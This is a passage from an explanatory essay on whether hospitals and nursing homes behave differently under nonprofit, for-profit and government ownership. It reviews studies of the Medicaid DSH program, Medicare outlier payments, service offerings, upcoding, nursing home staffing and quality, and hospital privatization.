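A few extra patients could greatly increase payments to a hospital just below the threshold. A hospital with 12,500 Medicaid patient-days a year would get nothing at 24 percent and $3 million at 25 percent, about what Duggan calculated for an average hospital in that position. Hospitals already above the threshold earned at least 40 percent more than before for each additional Medicaid patient. Uninsured patients counted toward the threshold but brought no daily payment, so they remained unprofitable.

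Duggan studied the 397 general hospitals that operated in California from 1987 to 1995. In 1990, 209 were nonprofit, 104 for-profit and 84 public. If the non-distribution constraint mattered most, the for-profits should have pursued the newly profitable patients hardest. If altruism mattered most, nonprofit and public hospitals should have spent more of the proceeds on the poor. If soft budgets mattered most, public hospitals should hardly have reacted.

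Both nonprofit and for-profit hospitals sought Medicaid patients, while public hospitals did not. Public hospitals' share of the state's Medicaid hospital patients fell from 42.5 percent in 1990 to 29.3 percent in 1995, while the nonprofits' share rose from 45.1 to 55.8 percent and the for-profits' from 12.4 to 14.9 percent. Over the same period, the public hospitals' share of uninsured patients grew from 37.6 to 48 percent.

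California was also extending Medicaid to more people in these years, so a private hospital might have gained Medicaid patients because people it already treated had become eligible. Duggan allowed for this by predicting each hospital's Medicaid numbers from the race and zip codes of its earlier patients. He then compared hospitals with much to gain from DSH, defined as those with a low-income number above 15 percent, with hospitals that had little to gain. After the program began, for-profits with much to gain added about 540 more Medicaid patients a year than other for-profits, when the average hospital admitted about 2,000. The figure was about 700 for nonprofits and close to zero for public hospitals. The difference between nonprofits and for-profits could be due to chance. Admissions of uninsured patients showed no such pattern.

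Duggan concluded that barring nonprofits from distributing profits does not make them less responsive to money. This may be true only for large sums. A gain of $3 million was probably enough to motivate even managers who could take it only as perks, but nonprofits might have responded less than for-profits to a much smaller one.

### Where the money went

Public hospitals qualified for about $1.63 billion of the $1.72 billion that the program paid out in its first year, but they were no better off, because local governments cut their subsidies to these hospitals by an estimated $1.04 for every dollar of DSH money the hospitals received. In the simplest case, a county pays $100 into the fund, its hospital gets back $200 with the federal match, and the county lowers the hospital's subsidy by $200. The hospital has gained nothing and the county is $100 ahead. This fits the soft budget explanation.

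Private hospitals kept their DSH money and put most of it into financial assets. Each $100 raised a nonprofit's net worth (its assets minus its debts) by $85 and a for-profit's by $100. Neither kind detectably increased its operating costs or its spending on buildings and equipment.

Poor patients might still have gained by moving to private hospitals. Duggan tested this with infant deaths, because births accounted for most Medicaid hospital stays and newborns moved to private hospitals more than other Medicaid patients did. Infant mortality in California fell from 0.75 percent in 1990 to 0.59 percent in 1995. But it fell no faster in zip codes where more newborns had moved, or where hospitals had received more DSH money.

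### Were the nonprofits' managers altruistic?

Duggan concluded that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than managers of for-profits. His evidence about the nonprofits is fairly strong. The best estimate is that none of their DSH money went into higher operating costs, and the margin of error allows for at most about 40 cents of each dollar. The comparison with for-profits is much weaker. For-profits received only a small part of the money, and the estimates for them are so imprecise that they could have spent far more or far less of it than the nonprofits did.

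A manager who cared about poor patients might well have saved the money too. The private hospitals that qualified had seen no growth in their combined net worth between 1985 and 1990, and a reserve could keep a hospital from having to close a clinic in a bad year. A nonprofit cannot pay its reserve out to owners, so the money could still have reached patients after Duggan's data end. His study could not test the motives of public managers, because they never had the extra money to spend.

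A more recent study, *Turbocharging Profits?* (Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny, 2024), found that nonprofits did spend a windfall on care. It examined a loophole in Medicare, which pays hospitals a fixed price for most stays but adds an "outlier payment" when a patient is unusually expensive. Medicare estimated the cost of a stay by multiplying the hospital's list price by a ratio of costs to list prices that was often three or four years old. A hospital that raised its list prices quickly could therefore make ordinary patients look expensive.

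Suppose Medicare pays a fixed $10,000 for a treatment, plus 80 percent of any cost above $30,000. A patient costs the hospital $25,000, the list price is $50,000, and the ratio of cost to list price that Medicare has on file is one half. Medicare correctly estimates the cost at $25,000 and pays nothing extra. If the hospital doubles its list price, Medicare estimates the cost at $50,000 and pays an extra $16,000 for the same care.

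Gupta and colleagues estimate that hospitals gained more than $3 billion from Medicare this way between 1998 and 2003. For-profits made up about 15 percent of all hospitals but nearly 40 percent of the tenth whose list prices grew fastest. Almost no government hospitals used the loophole, as the soft budget theory predicts. The researchers compared 120 hospitals that used the loophole with 1,396 that did not use it but had faced similar cuts in Medicare payments.

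The average nonprofit that used the loophole spent about 75 percent of its extra revenue on operating costs. Its death rate among emergency patients fell by 0.4 percentage points, or about 3 percent of the earlier rate, but readmissions rose. The for-profits moved more than all of the extra revenue off their own books, presumably to their parent companies. They also cut staff, with no detectable change in their death rates.

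The for-profit result depends heavily on one company. Tenet, a national chain, owned three-quarters of the for-profit hospitals that used the loophole. Its five highest-paid executives received $92.5 million in 2001, including stock options, and its shareholders received $923 million between 2000 and 2004. Gupta and colleagues found no increase in executive pay at the nonprofits. Another chain might have used the money differently, so the study is better evidence about nonprofits than about for-profits in general.

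It is unclear why nonprofits saved the DSH money but spent the loophole money. Gupta and colleagues suggest that managers saw the loophole money as temporary and not quite legitimate, and so spent it on immediate needs instead of adding it to reserves. They also note that organizations often spend government money on its intended purpose, which for outlier payments is hospital care. But that doesn't explain the difference, because DSH money was also meant for hospital care. A simpler possibility is that the hospitals using the loophole had just lost Medicare revenue and needed the money to avoid cutting services. None of these explanations has strong support, so the two studies together don't settle whether nonprofits generally spend extra money on patients.

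### Which services hospitals offer

The services a hospital offers also show its priorities, and its adherence to its mission is easiest to see in those that lose money. Horwitz (2005), in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, studied more than 30 services in urban American hospitals from 1988 to 2000. She used research literature, trade publications, Medicare reports and interviews to classify each service as relatively profitable, relatively unprofitable or variable. She then estimated how likely hospitals of each legal form were to offer each service, controlling for size, region, teaching status and the characteristics of the nearby population.

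Open-heart surgery was profitable because most patients had Medicare, which paid well for it. Psychiatric emergency care lost money because many patients had Medicaid or no insurance. A hospital could also lower its legal risk by not offering it. Federal law requires emergency rooms to stabilize patients only within their capabilities, so a hospital without psychiatric staff could transfer these patients more easily. Home health care, in which nurses visit patients after they leave the hospital, went from profitable to unprofitable after Congress cut Medicare's generous payments for it in 1997.

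| Estimated percentage of hospitals offering the service | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery, average 1988–2000 | 40.9 | 33.6 | 27.9 |
| Psychiatric emergency care, average 1988–2000 | 41 | 48 | 56 |
| Home health care, 1988 | 17.5 | 40.9 | 38.1 |
| Home health care, 1996 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| Change in home health care, 1997–2000 (percentage points) | −37.5 | −7.7 | −1.5 |

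Horwitz and Austin Nichols repeated the comparison in *Hospital Service Offerings Still Differ Substantially by Ownership Type* (2022), using data on about 2,500 urban hospitals from 2004 to 2019. Hospitals of every form were more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one. The gap was 31.5 percentage points at for-profits, 27.3 at nonprofits and 22.2 at government hospitals. Healthcare Economist (2022) and Healthcare Dive both report these gaps as percentages rather than percentage points.

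Nonprofit hospitals were 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and government hospitals were 9 points more likely, according to Horwitz's 2025 testimony to a committee of Congress, *Testimony of Jill R. Horwitz*. The testimony also says that nonprofits were 4.2 points and government hospitals 9.3 points less likely to offer profitable services. Those two numbers probably measure how much more strongly for-profits favored profitable services over unprofitable ones, because they exactly match the differences between for-profits' gap between the two kinds of service and the other hospitals' gaps (31.5 − 27.3 and 31.5 − 22.2). If so, nonprofits offered profitable services about as often as for-profits overall, and the main difference was in the unprofitable ones. For-profits were still much more likely to offer heart surgery, as Healthcare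 Dive reported, and less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care, addiction treatment, HIV care, obstetrics and hospices.

These studies are weaker evidence of cause and effect than Duggan's. No outside event determined which hospitals were for-profit, and a company that wants profitable patients can choose where to build. Horwitz controlled for the age, race and income of people living within ten miles, but hospitals in similar areas may still attract different patients. She did not rely on hospitals that changed form, because they were few and often in financial trouble. The profitability categories are also approximate. Horwitz, Nikpay and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, classified services by how profitable a typical administrator would reasonably expect them to be, so a service classed as profitable may lose money at a particular hospital.

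*Hospital Ownership Type and Service* reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It estimated what hospitals would have earned with and without a service, and compared these estimates with the hospitals' actual choices. It found that nonprofits valued providing services, relative to profit, much more than for-profits did.

Nonprofit hospitals may earn less from patient care partly because they offer more unprofitable services. The Center for American Progress reports operating margins of 13 percent for for-profit hospitals, 4 percent for nonprofits and −1 percent for government hospitals, and attributes part of the difference to the services they offer. But nonprofits also dropped unprofitable services after the stock market fell in 2008, according to Horwitz and Nichols, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*.

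### Free care for people who cannot pay

Free care is the traditional reason for exempting nonprofit hospitals from tax. *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits* (Capps, Carlton and David, 2017) examined free care at California hospitals from 2001 to 2011 and found that, for their size, nonprofits gave only marginally more than for-profits, while government hospitals gave far more.

They mainly asked whether nonprofits give more free care when they face less competition. Hospitals seeking to merge have sometimes told courts that nonprofit status makes a merger harmless or even useful. The argument has some logic, because a hospital can pay for free care by charging insured patients more than their treatment costs, but a rival can attract those patients with a lower price. With no rivals nearby, a hospital sincerely committed to its mission could keep its prices high and treat more people for free.

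Capps and colleagues found no sign that nonprofits in less competitive markets provided more free care, or that they were more likely than for-profits to add unprofitable services when competition fell. Hospitals often value free care at list prices, and the reported dollar amount more than tripled over the period, while the volume of hospital care given to uninsured patients grew by only half. Capps and colleagues therefore preferred to measure volume, counting each uninsured patient in proportion to the usual cost of the treatment. This leaves out patients who were not admitted, but their dollar measures, which include them, led to the same conclusion.

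These findings are consistent with Horwitz's. Federal law requires both for-profit and nonprofit hospitals to treat emergencies whether or not the patient can pay, so much of their free care is mandatory, while keeping a psychiatric emergency unit open is usually voluntary. Spending on free care can therefore be an incomplete measure of how well a hospital adheres to its mission, though it is still relevant to whether the tax exemption is worth its cost.

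### Billing for higher-paid diagnoses

Medicare's fixed prices depend on the diagnosis, so a hospital can earn more by recording a more serious illness, which is known as upcoding. Silverman and Skinner studied pneumonia and other respiratory infections (*Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, a 2001 working paper published in a journal in 2004 as *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership*). Doctors often have trouble telling the two apart, but Medicare paid about $2,000 more for the other respiratory infections than for pneumonia.

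Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these cases billed at the highest rate rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofit hospitals, 23 points at for-profits and 37 points at hospitals that had converted to for-profit status. The difference probably reflects upcoding, although billing records cannot confirm which illness a given patient had. Patients at for-profits are unlikely to have become sicker so much faster than patients elsewhere, and the share fell after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity made upcoding riskier. Nonprofits upcoded too, and those in markets with many for-profits did so almost as much as their rivals.

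### New incentives and standing commitments

Duggan found that nonprofits and for-profits responded alike to a new payment, while Horwitz found that they offered different services. Both can be right, because Duggan measured how hospitals changed what they did, and most of Horwitz's figures describe what hospitals were already doing.

In a hypothetical example, a psychiatric emergency unit loses 30 units of money a year. A nonprofit hospital's managers keep the unit open because they think it is worth 40 to the community, while a for-profit hospital's owners value it at 10 and never open one. The state then offers 100 to any hospital that admits more Medicaid patients. Both hospitals accept, and the nonprofit can do so without closing its unit. A study that compared only new admissions would find no difference between the hospitals and miss the large difference in their services.

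The home health figures fit this account less well. Changes in Medicare's payments also changed hospitals' incentives, and for-profits responded far more strongly than nonprofits, both when the service became profitable and when it stopped being profitable. Nonprofits had less room to expand because more of them already offered the service in 1988, but that cannot explain why so few of them dropped it after 1997.

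The difference may depend on what hospitals had to do for the money. DSH rewarded them for treating more poor people, which most nonprofits could regard as part of their purpose. After 1997, keeping a home health service meant giving up money for the sake of patients, and nonprofits did so more often. Hospitals could gain from upcoding and the outlier loophole by stretching the rules, and for-profits did so more often. If so, nonprofits pursue money about as keenly as for-profits when it fits their mission, and less keenly when it conflicts with it. This explanation fits the four cases, but it was formed after the fact, and no study has tested it directly.

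Government hospitals gave the most free care and were the most likely to offer unprofitable services. The governments that control them often require them to serve people who cannot pay, and a manager has little to gain from avoiding such patients if the county will take back the savings. The pattern is therefore not clear evidence that their managers are more devoted to the poor. In California, the arrangement that left public hospitals caring for nearly half of uninsured patients also kept the money Congress intended for those hospitals from improving their care.

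## Nursing homes, where residents often cannot judge or leave

Most hospital patients go home within days, but nursing home residents may stay for years and depend on the home for washing, meals and medicines as well as nursing. Others stay for a few weeks to recover after leaving hospital. About 46 percent of people in the United States who reach 65 will need a nursing home, according to Healthcare Economist's *Effect of nursing home ownership on quality* (2013). Of the 9,510 American homes studied in *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types* (Miller, Simpson and colleagues, 2026), 74 percent were for-profit, 18 percent nonprofit and 8 percent government-run.

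If legal form matters because buyers cannot judge quality, it should matter more in nursing homes than in hospitals. Customers usually protect themselves by complaining or leaving. Ronald, McGregor and colleagues (2016) argue in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* that neither works well for people this frail. About half of the long-stay residents in the average American nursing home have dementia. A resident with dementia may be unable to tell her daughter that nobody turned her in bed last night. Moving her would be hard on her, and the daughter has no good way to know whether the next home would be better.

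The US government publishes star ratings to help families choose a home, but they are a poor guide to how much a home improves its patients' health. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2022), in *Producing Health*, estimated this improvement for about 14,000 homes and found that its correlation with the ratings was 0.23. They also cite evidence that homes overstated their staffing and brought in extra staff around inspection dates.

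Public payment gives homes another reason to skimp on care. Medicaid pays for about two-thirds of residents at a set daily rate, and nursing staff is a home's largest operating cost. A home with 100 residents that pays its nursing staff $25 an hour would save $10 per resident per day, or $365,000 a year, by cutting 24 minutes of daily care per resident, and the state would still pay the same rate. The owner of a for-profit home can keep that money, while a nonprofit manager can benefit from it only through perks. The incentive is weaker in states that base a home's rate on its own past costs, because cutting costs eventually lowers the rate.

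### What ordinary comparisons found

Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003, 74 of them from the United States. In 40 studies, every statistically significant comparison favored nonprofit homes. In 3, every significant comparison favored for-profits, and the rest had less consistent results. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers on each side, so it is unlikely to explain the imbalance. But the imbalance could still reflect differences between the residents of each kind of home if most of the studies failed to account for them.

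They also pooled the four most common measures of quality:

| Measure | Nonprofit relative to for-profit homes (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 (1.07 to 1.14) |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.91 (0.83 to 0.98) |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| Failings cited by inspectors | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |

Pressure ulcers are sores that develop when a person lies or sits too long in one position, and staff can prevent many of them by turning residents regularly. Based on the pooled figure, if 10 percent of residents in for-profit homes had these sores, about 9.2 percent in nonprofits would. Ronald and colleagues report an estimate that the United States would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran every home. The differences in restraint use and inspectors' findings also favored nonprofits but could be due to chance.

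Bos, Boselie and Trappenburg (2017), in *Financial performance, employee well-being, and client well-being*, reviewed 50 American studies published from 2004 to 2014. According to Anderson and colleagues, nonprofits had more staff in 9 of the 11 studies that compared staffing, and for-profits had higher staff turnover in 3 of 4. Pressure ulcers were more common at for-profits in 5 of 9 studies, and the other 4 found no significant difference. For-profits sent more residents to hospital in all 10 studies of hospitalization. All but one of the 50 studies compared homes at a single point in time, so they could not show whether care changed when a home changed owners.

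The pattern is less uniform outside the United States. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, found that for-profits did worse in five of six quality categories across 10,168 German homes. The for-profits also charged about 10 percent less, which may explain part of the gap. In England, the 2025 study *Resident funding and care home quality* found that inspectors were more likely to rate homes Good or Outstanding if local councils or charities ran them. The ratios, presumably of odds, were 2.18 for council homes and 1.35 for charity homes, compared with for-profits. On that reading, if three-quarters of for-profit homes earned such a rating, about 80 percent of charity homes and 87 percent of council homes would.

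In Sweden, however, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes. Privately run homes had fewer staff than public ones but did better on measures of how staff carried out care. Local governments still own most of the buildings that private operators run, so these operators have fewer decisions to make than American owners do.

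Bach-Mortensen and colleagues (2021) reviewed 32 studies of COVID-19 in nursing homes in five countries. According to a summary by Anderson and colleagues, infections and deaths were higher in for-profit homes in every study before adjustment, but the difference was not always statistically significant after adjustment. For-profit homes tended to be more crowded, and they differed from other homes in size and in their residents' vulnerability and ethnicity.

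Some of these adjustments may remove part of what the studies were meant to measure. A fair comparison has to adjust for residents' vulnerability to the virus, which owners don't control. But owners decide how many people share a room, so if for-profits had more deaths because their homes were more crowded, adjusting for crowding hides an effect of ownership. The smaller gap after adjustment is therefore weak evidence that ownership made no difference.

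### Comparing residents by the homes near them

Ordinary comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit homes cannot rule out selection. Sicker people have the most to lose from poor care, so their families may seek out nonprofits, and nonprofits may be more willing to admit expensive patients. Either would make nonprofits look worse than they are.

Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) addressed this with an instrumental variable called differential distance. The same five researchers used it again in *Effect of nursing home ownership on hospitalization of long-stay residents* (Hirth, Grabowski and colleagues, 2013), where it worked as follows.

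1. The researchers found the center of the zip code where each person had lived and measured the distance to the nearest nonprofit home and the nearest for-profit home.
2. They subtracted the second distance from the first. For someone 3 kilometers from a nonprofit and 1 kilometer from a for-profit, the differential distance is 2. For someone 1 kilometer from a nonprofit and 6 kilometers from a for-profit, it is −5.
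3. They measured how well this number predicted which kind of home a person entered. Each extra kilometer lowered the chance of entering a nonprofit by about half a percentage point. In the half of the sample with the lower numbers, 40.7 percent of people entered a nonprofit, compared with 16.2 percent in the other half.
4. They compared what happened to people with different distances, allowing for age, illnesses, income, state and other factors, and attributed the remaining difference to the kind of home.

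The method works only if people near a nonprofit home are as healthy as people near a for-profit one. Hirth and colleagues argued that old people seldom move, and that an area's share of nonprofits mostly reflects history, such as a city's age and charitable traditions.

The researchers also tested whether people living near nonprofit homes simply preferred them. Nearly 5,000 people had entered a home more than 100 kilometers from their old address, perhaps often to be near family. If such a preference existed, those from areas with nonprofits close by should have chosen nonprofits more often there too. But how much closer they had lived to a nonprofit than to a for-profit home had almost no effect on their choice.

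The two halves of the sample differed slightly. In the half with nonprofits relatively close, 16.4 percent of people had heart failure and 50.9 percent qualified for Medicaid, compared with 17.7 and 54.4 percent in the other half. Most other illnesses were also slightly less common in the first half. Hirth and colleagues controlled for these differences, but unrecorded illnesses may have been less common there too.

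That matters because the method magnifies small differences. When Hirth and colleagues simply split the sample in half, they estimated that nonprofits lowered the chance of hospitalization within 90 days by 2.85 percentage points. But only 24.5 more people in every 100 entered a nonprofit in one half than in the other, so a gap of about 0.7 points between the halves' hospitalization rates would be enough to produce that estimate. A slight difference in health between the halves could explain part of that gap.

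Grabowski and colleagues applied the method to a national group of patients who entered nursing homes between January 2004 and June 2005 to recover from an illness or operation. Nonprofits' patients had fewer hospitalizations within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning. Healthcare Economist notes that an ordinary comparison of the same patients gave results that varied by measure. Only the instrument produced consistent results, which suggests that selection had hidden some of the nonprofits' advantage among short-term patients.

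### Sent to hospital or treated in the home

Hirth and colleagues followed 278,848 people who entered 13,874 homes during the same 18 months and stayed at least 90 days. Of them, 28.5 percent were in nonprofits. The researchers left out government homes, which often serve particular groups such as veterans, but including them barely changed the results.

Hospital stays are risky for such residents, who often pick up infections there and come back weaker. But a home may have a financial reason to send them, because caring for someone with pneumonia takes extra staff time, while Medicare usually pays the hospital bill.

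Hirth and colleagues considered three reasons why nonprofits might send fewer residents to hospital. Their residents might be healthier, their care might prevent more illness, or they might treat sick residents in the home when a for-profit would send them to hospital. To separate prevention from treatment in the home, the researchers used an official list of conditions for which good routine care can often prevent a hospital stay. Better preventive care should mainly reduce hospital stays for those conditions.

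| Outcome | Percent of all residents | Nonprofit difference, ordinary comparison (points) | Nonprofit difference, using distance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalized within 90 days | 17.9 | −1.9 | −3.1 |
| Hospitalized within 180 days | 27.8 | −3.0 | −4.9 |
| Preventable hospital stay within 180 days | 5.9 | −0.8 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Other hospital stay within 180 days | 21.9 | −2.1 | −4.9 |
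| Died within 180 days without a hospital stay | 10.5 | 0.0 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) |

The gap in hospitalization remained after the correction, and the estimate grew to about a sixth of the average rate. The increase could be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that nonprofits had sicker residents. But the results don't suggest that nonprofits had lower hospitalization rates because their residents were healthier. The method doesn't automatically favor nonprofits. Hirth and colleagues cite a study of dialysis centers by Brooks and colleagues (2006) in which a similar distance measure eliminated the link between ownership and survival.

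The gap in preventable hospital stays disappeared. Hirth and colleagues therefore thought the more likely explanation was that nonprofits were more willing to treat sick residents in the home, not that they kept residents healthier. If nonprofits had been holding back residents who needed a hospital, more would probably have died in the home, and there was no sign of that. Treating pneumonia in a familiar bed, with nurses who know the resident, may be better care even if it does nothing to prevent pneumonia.

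Hirth and colleagues were puzzled that the whole difference lay in hospital stays classed as unpreventable, since nonprofits employ more registered nurses, who should also catch illness early. But the classification is rough. By one method, 23 percent of nursing home residents' hospital stays were avoidable, and by another, 67 percent were.

### Staffing, payment and a rule that never took effect

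Researchers can measure staffing more reliably than health, especially now that American homes submit payroll records. Using these records for 2018 and 2019, Miller and colleagues found that nonprofits provided 4.03 hours of nursing care per resident per day, government homes 3.69 and for-profits 3.62. Nonprofits provided 11 percent more than for-profits, the same difference Comondore and colleagues found when they pooled much older studies. Nonprofits used more registered nurses and aides, and slightly fewer licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses.

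For-profits had fewer staff than nonprofits even when Medicaid paid both similar rates. Among homes that received $175 a day or less, nonprofits provided 3.79 hours of care and for-profits 3.35. Homes of every legal form had more staff where Medicaid paid more. After adjustment for other factors, homes with rates above $300 provided about half an hour more care than those with the lowest rates, a larger difference than the average gap between nonprofits and for-profits.

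At payment rates above $250 a day, staffing kept rising with the rate in nonprofits but mostly leveled off in for-profits. Miller and colleagues suggest that for-profits may pay the extra money to their owners or spend it on other things, such as food or therapy. Fewer than a tenth of homes received that much, so this evidence is thin.

The study can't show that higher payments cause better staffing. A home that has always employed many nurses may receive a higher rate because its state bases rates on past costs. Miller and colleagues dismissed this concern because rates depend on past rather than current costs, but homes that were well staffed in the past probably still are.

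A government can count the hours staff work even if it cannot check whether they are kind or attentive. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid set national minimums of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. Forecasts suggested only about a fifth of homes would comply. Based on the 2018–2019 figures, the average nonprofit would have met all three minimums. The average for-profit would have met the total, narrowly missed the minimum for registered nurses (0.54) and fallen well short on aides (2.20).

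Two federal courts struck the rule down, and the agency repealed it in December 2025. *Exploring the Relationship Between Nursing Staff and Family Members' Appraisal*, a 2025 study of homes in Maryland, found that families gave better ratings, both overall and for care and security, to homes that met the rule's minimum for aides. But those homes may also have been better in other ways.

### Differences among homes of the same form

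Einav and colleagues provide the best comparison of the ownership gap with the variation among nursing homes. They used health assessments of about 6 million Medicare patients who entered nursing homes after a hospital stay from 2011 to 2016. They built an index of how likely a patient was to be well enough to go home within a week, and estimated how much each nursing home raised that index in the first 30 days. They used distance to correct for which patients chose which nursing home, and also allowed for patients who left before the second assessment.

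The average home raised the index by 4.9 percentage points. Nonprofits raised it by 5.5 points and for-profits by 4.8, a gap of 0.7. The gap between a home near the top (better than 90 percent of homes) and one near the bottom (better than only 10 percent) was 5.6 points, eight times as large. Each point means reaching a given level of health roughly a day sooner, so a patient would get there less than a day sooner in the average nonprofit than in the average for-profit, but almost six days sooner in a home near the top than in one near the bottom. The correlation between for-profit status and a home's result was −0.134, so ownership accounts for about 2 percent of the variation.

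For-profit homes also differ in how hard they pursue profit. Ronald and colleagues describe a study that sorted 952 for-profit homes in California into four groups by profit. Inspectors had found more serious failings in the most profitable group than in the other three. The theory predicts this, since an owner who cuts more corners should earn more. But it also means that many for-profit owners did not cut costs that far. The variation may partly depend on who the owners are, including private equity funds, and on whether nearby homes are nonprofits.

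The gap in staffing is larger relative to the variation among homes. Nonprofits provided about 25 minutes more care per resident per day than for-profits. That is about a fifth of the difference between the best-staffed and worst-staffed tenths of homes in 2022, which was at least two hours. Staffing may be the better guide for people who live in a nursing home permanently, because Einav and colleagues studied only short-term Medicare patients, who were there to recover and go home.

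## What changes when the owner changes

A nonprofit nursing home and a for-profit one may differ in location, history and residents as well as in owner. Researchers can avoid many of these differences by studying the same organization before and after its owner changes, because its building and town stay the same. Such changes are fairly common. Cutler and Horwitz counted 330 nonprofit hospitals, about 7 percent of the total, that became for-profit companies between 1970 and 1995.

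### Comparing the same organization before and after

Studies of ownership changes usually compare institutions before and after the change with similar ones that kept their owner, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose 10 percent of patients died at a group of hospitals before they changed owner and 10.5 percent afterward. Over the same years, the death rate at similar hospitals that kept their owner fell from 10 to 9.5 percent because treatment was improving everywhere. If the first group would have improved as much under its old owner, the change of owner raised its death rate by 1 percentage point, twice the observed increase.

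The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without a change of owner, which is doubtful because organizations often change owner when they are in trouble. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) describes conversion to for-profit status as usually a last resort for a hospital that would otherwise close. Prior trouble can bias the results either way. If a hospital was already losing its best nurses, its care might have kept getting worse under the old owner, so the estimate can overstate the harm from conversion. If it changed hands after an unusually bad year, its finances would probably have recovered somewhat anyway, so the estimate can overstate the benefit. *Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions* (2003) reports that profit margins rose after hospitals converted to either government or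 for-profit ownership, so some of the improvement may follow any change of owner.

For each year before the sale, researchers compare organizations that were sold with those that weren't. If the two groups' results moved in parallel for five years and diverged only after the sale, a decline already under way is unlikely to explain the difference. But this check cannot detect trouble that managers saw coming, such as the loss of a contract with a large insurer, if they sold before it affected the figures.

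In *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, Sloan stressed the need to ask what would have happened without the sale. A hospital that cuts staff under a new owner might have cut more, or closed, if no buyer had appeared. He also warned that some changes in the first few years come from the change of owner itself, whatever the new owner's legal form.

### Public hospitals that went private

*The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), the largest American study of this kind, covers 258 state and local hospitals that passed to private control between 2000 and 2018, nearly a quarter of the country's state and local hospitals. It counts a hospital as privatized if a private organization took over its management. In nearly 60 percent of the deals, the government kept the building and other assets. For-profit companies took over in only 28 percent of the deals, and nonprofits in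 the rest.

The researchers compared these hospitals with 802 that stayed public and were at least 15 miles from any privatized hospital, which made patients less likely to move between the two groups. The groups had followed similar trends in the five years before privatization.

Before they were privatized, the hospitals were losing about $335 per patient, or 4 percent of revenue. Afterward, revenue per patient rose by about 6 percent, or $485, enough on its own to produce a small surplus. Spending on staff fell by nearly 9 percent per patient. The hospitals employed about 8 percent fewer people for the same amount of work, mostly by cutting staff such as technicians, office workers and managers. The number of nurses per patient hardly changed.

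Total admissions fell by 8.4 percent. Medicaid admissions fell by nearly 15 percent, while Medicare admissions fell by about 5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Medicaid patients had made up 20 percent of admissions but accounted for 30 percent of the decline. The likely reason is that Medicaid patients bring in less money. In California, Medicaid paid about 15 percent less than Medicare for a hospital stay and 40 percent less than private insurers.

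Fewer admissions at one hospital might do little harm if patients could go to another nearby. The average privatized hospital had 24 percent of the beds in its area, so a 15 percent drop in its Medicaid admissions would lower the area's by 3.6 percent if no other hospital took the patients. The estimated drop for the area was about 4 percent, which suggests that other hospitals took few of them, although the estimate was statistically significant only with controls for local economic conditions. Patients not on Medicaid seem mostly to have found a bed elsewhere.

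Medicaid admissions fell by about 12 percent in areas with few competing hospitals and in poorer areas. Those drops were too large to have come from the privatized hospitals alone, so nearby hospitals must have admitted fewer Medicaid patients too. In *Study*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute he directs, Duggan attributes this more to necessity than to greed, because hospitals in poor areas were already short of money.

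The 2023 paper had no data on deaths, so Duggan and colleagues could not test whether the drop in hospital stays only meant less unnecessary care. In the latest version, they report that mortality rose among people aged 65 and over, and among those aged 55 to 64, particularly in low-income areas. They estimate that by the end of the study period the 258 privatizations were causing about 920 extra deaths a year and saving local governments $694 million a year.

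Privatization saved about $2.7 million per hospital and led to about 3.6 extra deaths, or $750,000 saved for each extra death. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so privatization looks like a bad bargain by that standard. The comparison is rough, because many of the people who died were old and ill. The savings also exclude the higher prices that Duggan and colleagues found private operators charged, which would make the bargain worse.

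The estimate could overstate the harm if some privatized hospitals would otherwise have closed. Duggan told The Nation's Health that deaths also rise, on average, when public hospitals close. But 41 public hospitals closed over the same period, far fewer than were privatized, and the comparison group included public hospitals that later closed. Still, a hospital that was losing money may have been more likely to close than the average hospital in that group.

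The higher death rate doesn't show that for-profit buyers behaved worse than nonprofit ones. The 2023 version compares the two kinds of buyer, but not on deaths. Hospitals that nonprofits took over admitted 14.6 percent fewer patients overall and about 19 percent fewer on Medicaid. Hospitals that for-profits took over admitted 6.6 percent more patients overall but about 6 percent fewer on Medicaid. For-profit buyers seem to have sought growth among patients whose insurers paid more, while nonprofit buyers seem to have shrunk their hospitals. If anything, for-profits also cut staff less. Duggan and colleagues put little weight on these estimates because they are imprecise. Still, the estimates suggest that a nonprofit buyer didn't guarantee that a hospital would keep treating as many poor patients.

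The evidence from Europe is mixed. German hospitals that became for-profit used their resources more efficiently, with no sign of higher in-hospital mortality, according to *Changes in hospital efficiency after privatization*. German hospitals had to publish quality reports, according to the paper, and privatized ones were often in areas with too many hospitals, where they could lose patients if their care was poor. The American privatizations hurt access most where there was little competition, so the German and American findings may be compatible.

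Goodair and Reeves (2024) reviewed studies from several countries and, according to Medical Xpress (2024), found that greater privatization was generally associated with worse care, including fewer cleaning staff per patient and more infections. Anderson and colleagues describe the review's results on quality as mixed. In England, each extra percentage point of health spending that went to for-profit contractors was associated with a 0.38 percent rise the next year in deaths that good treatment should prevent, according to an abstract reprinted by PNHP, an American group that campaigns for public health insurance. That study compared areas rather than hospitals that changed owner, and areas that outsource more may have more of these deaths for other reasons.

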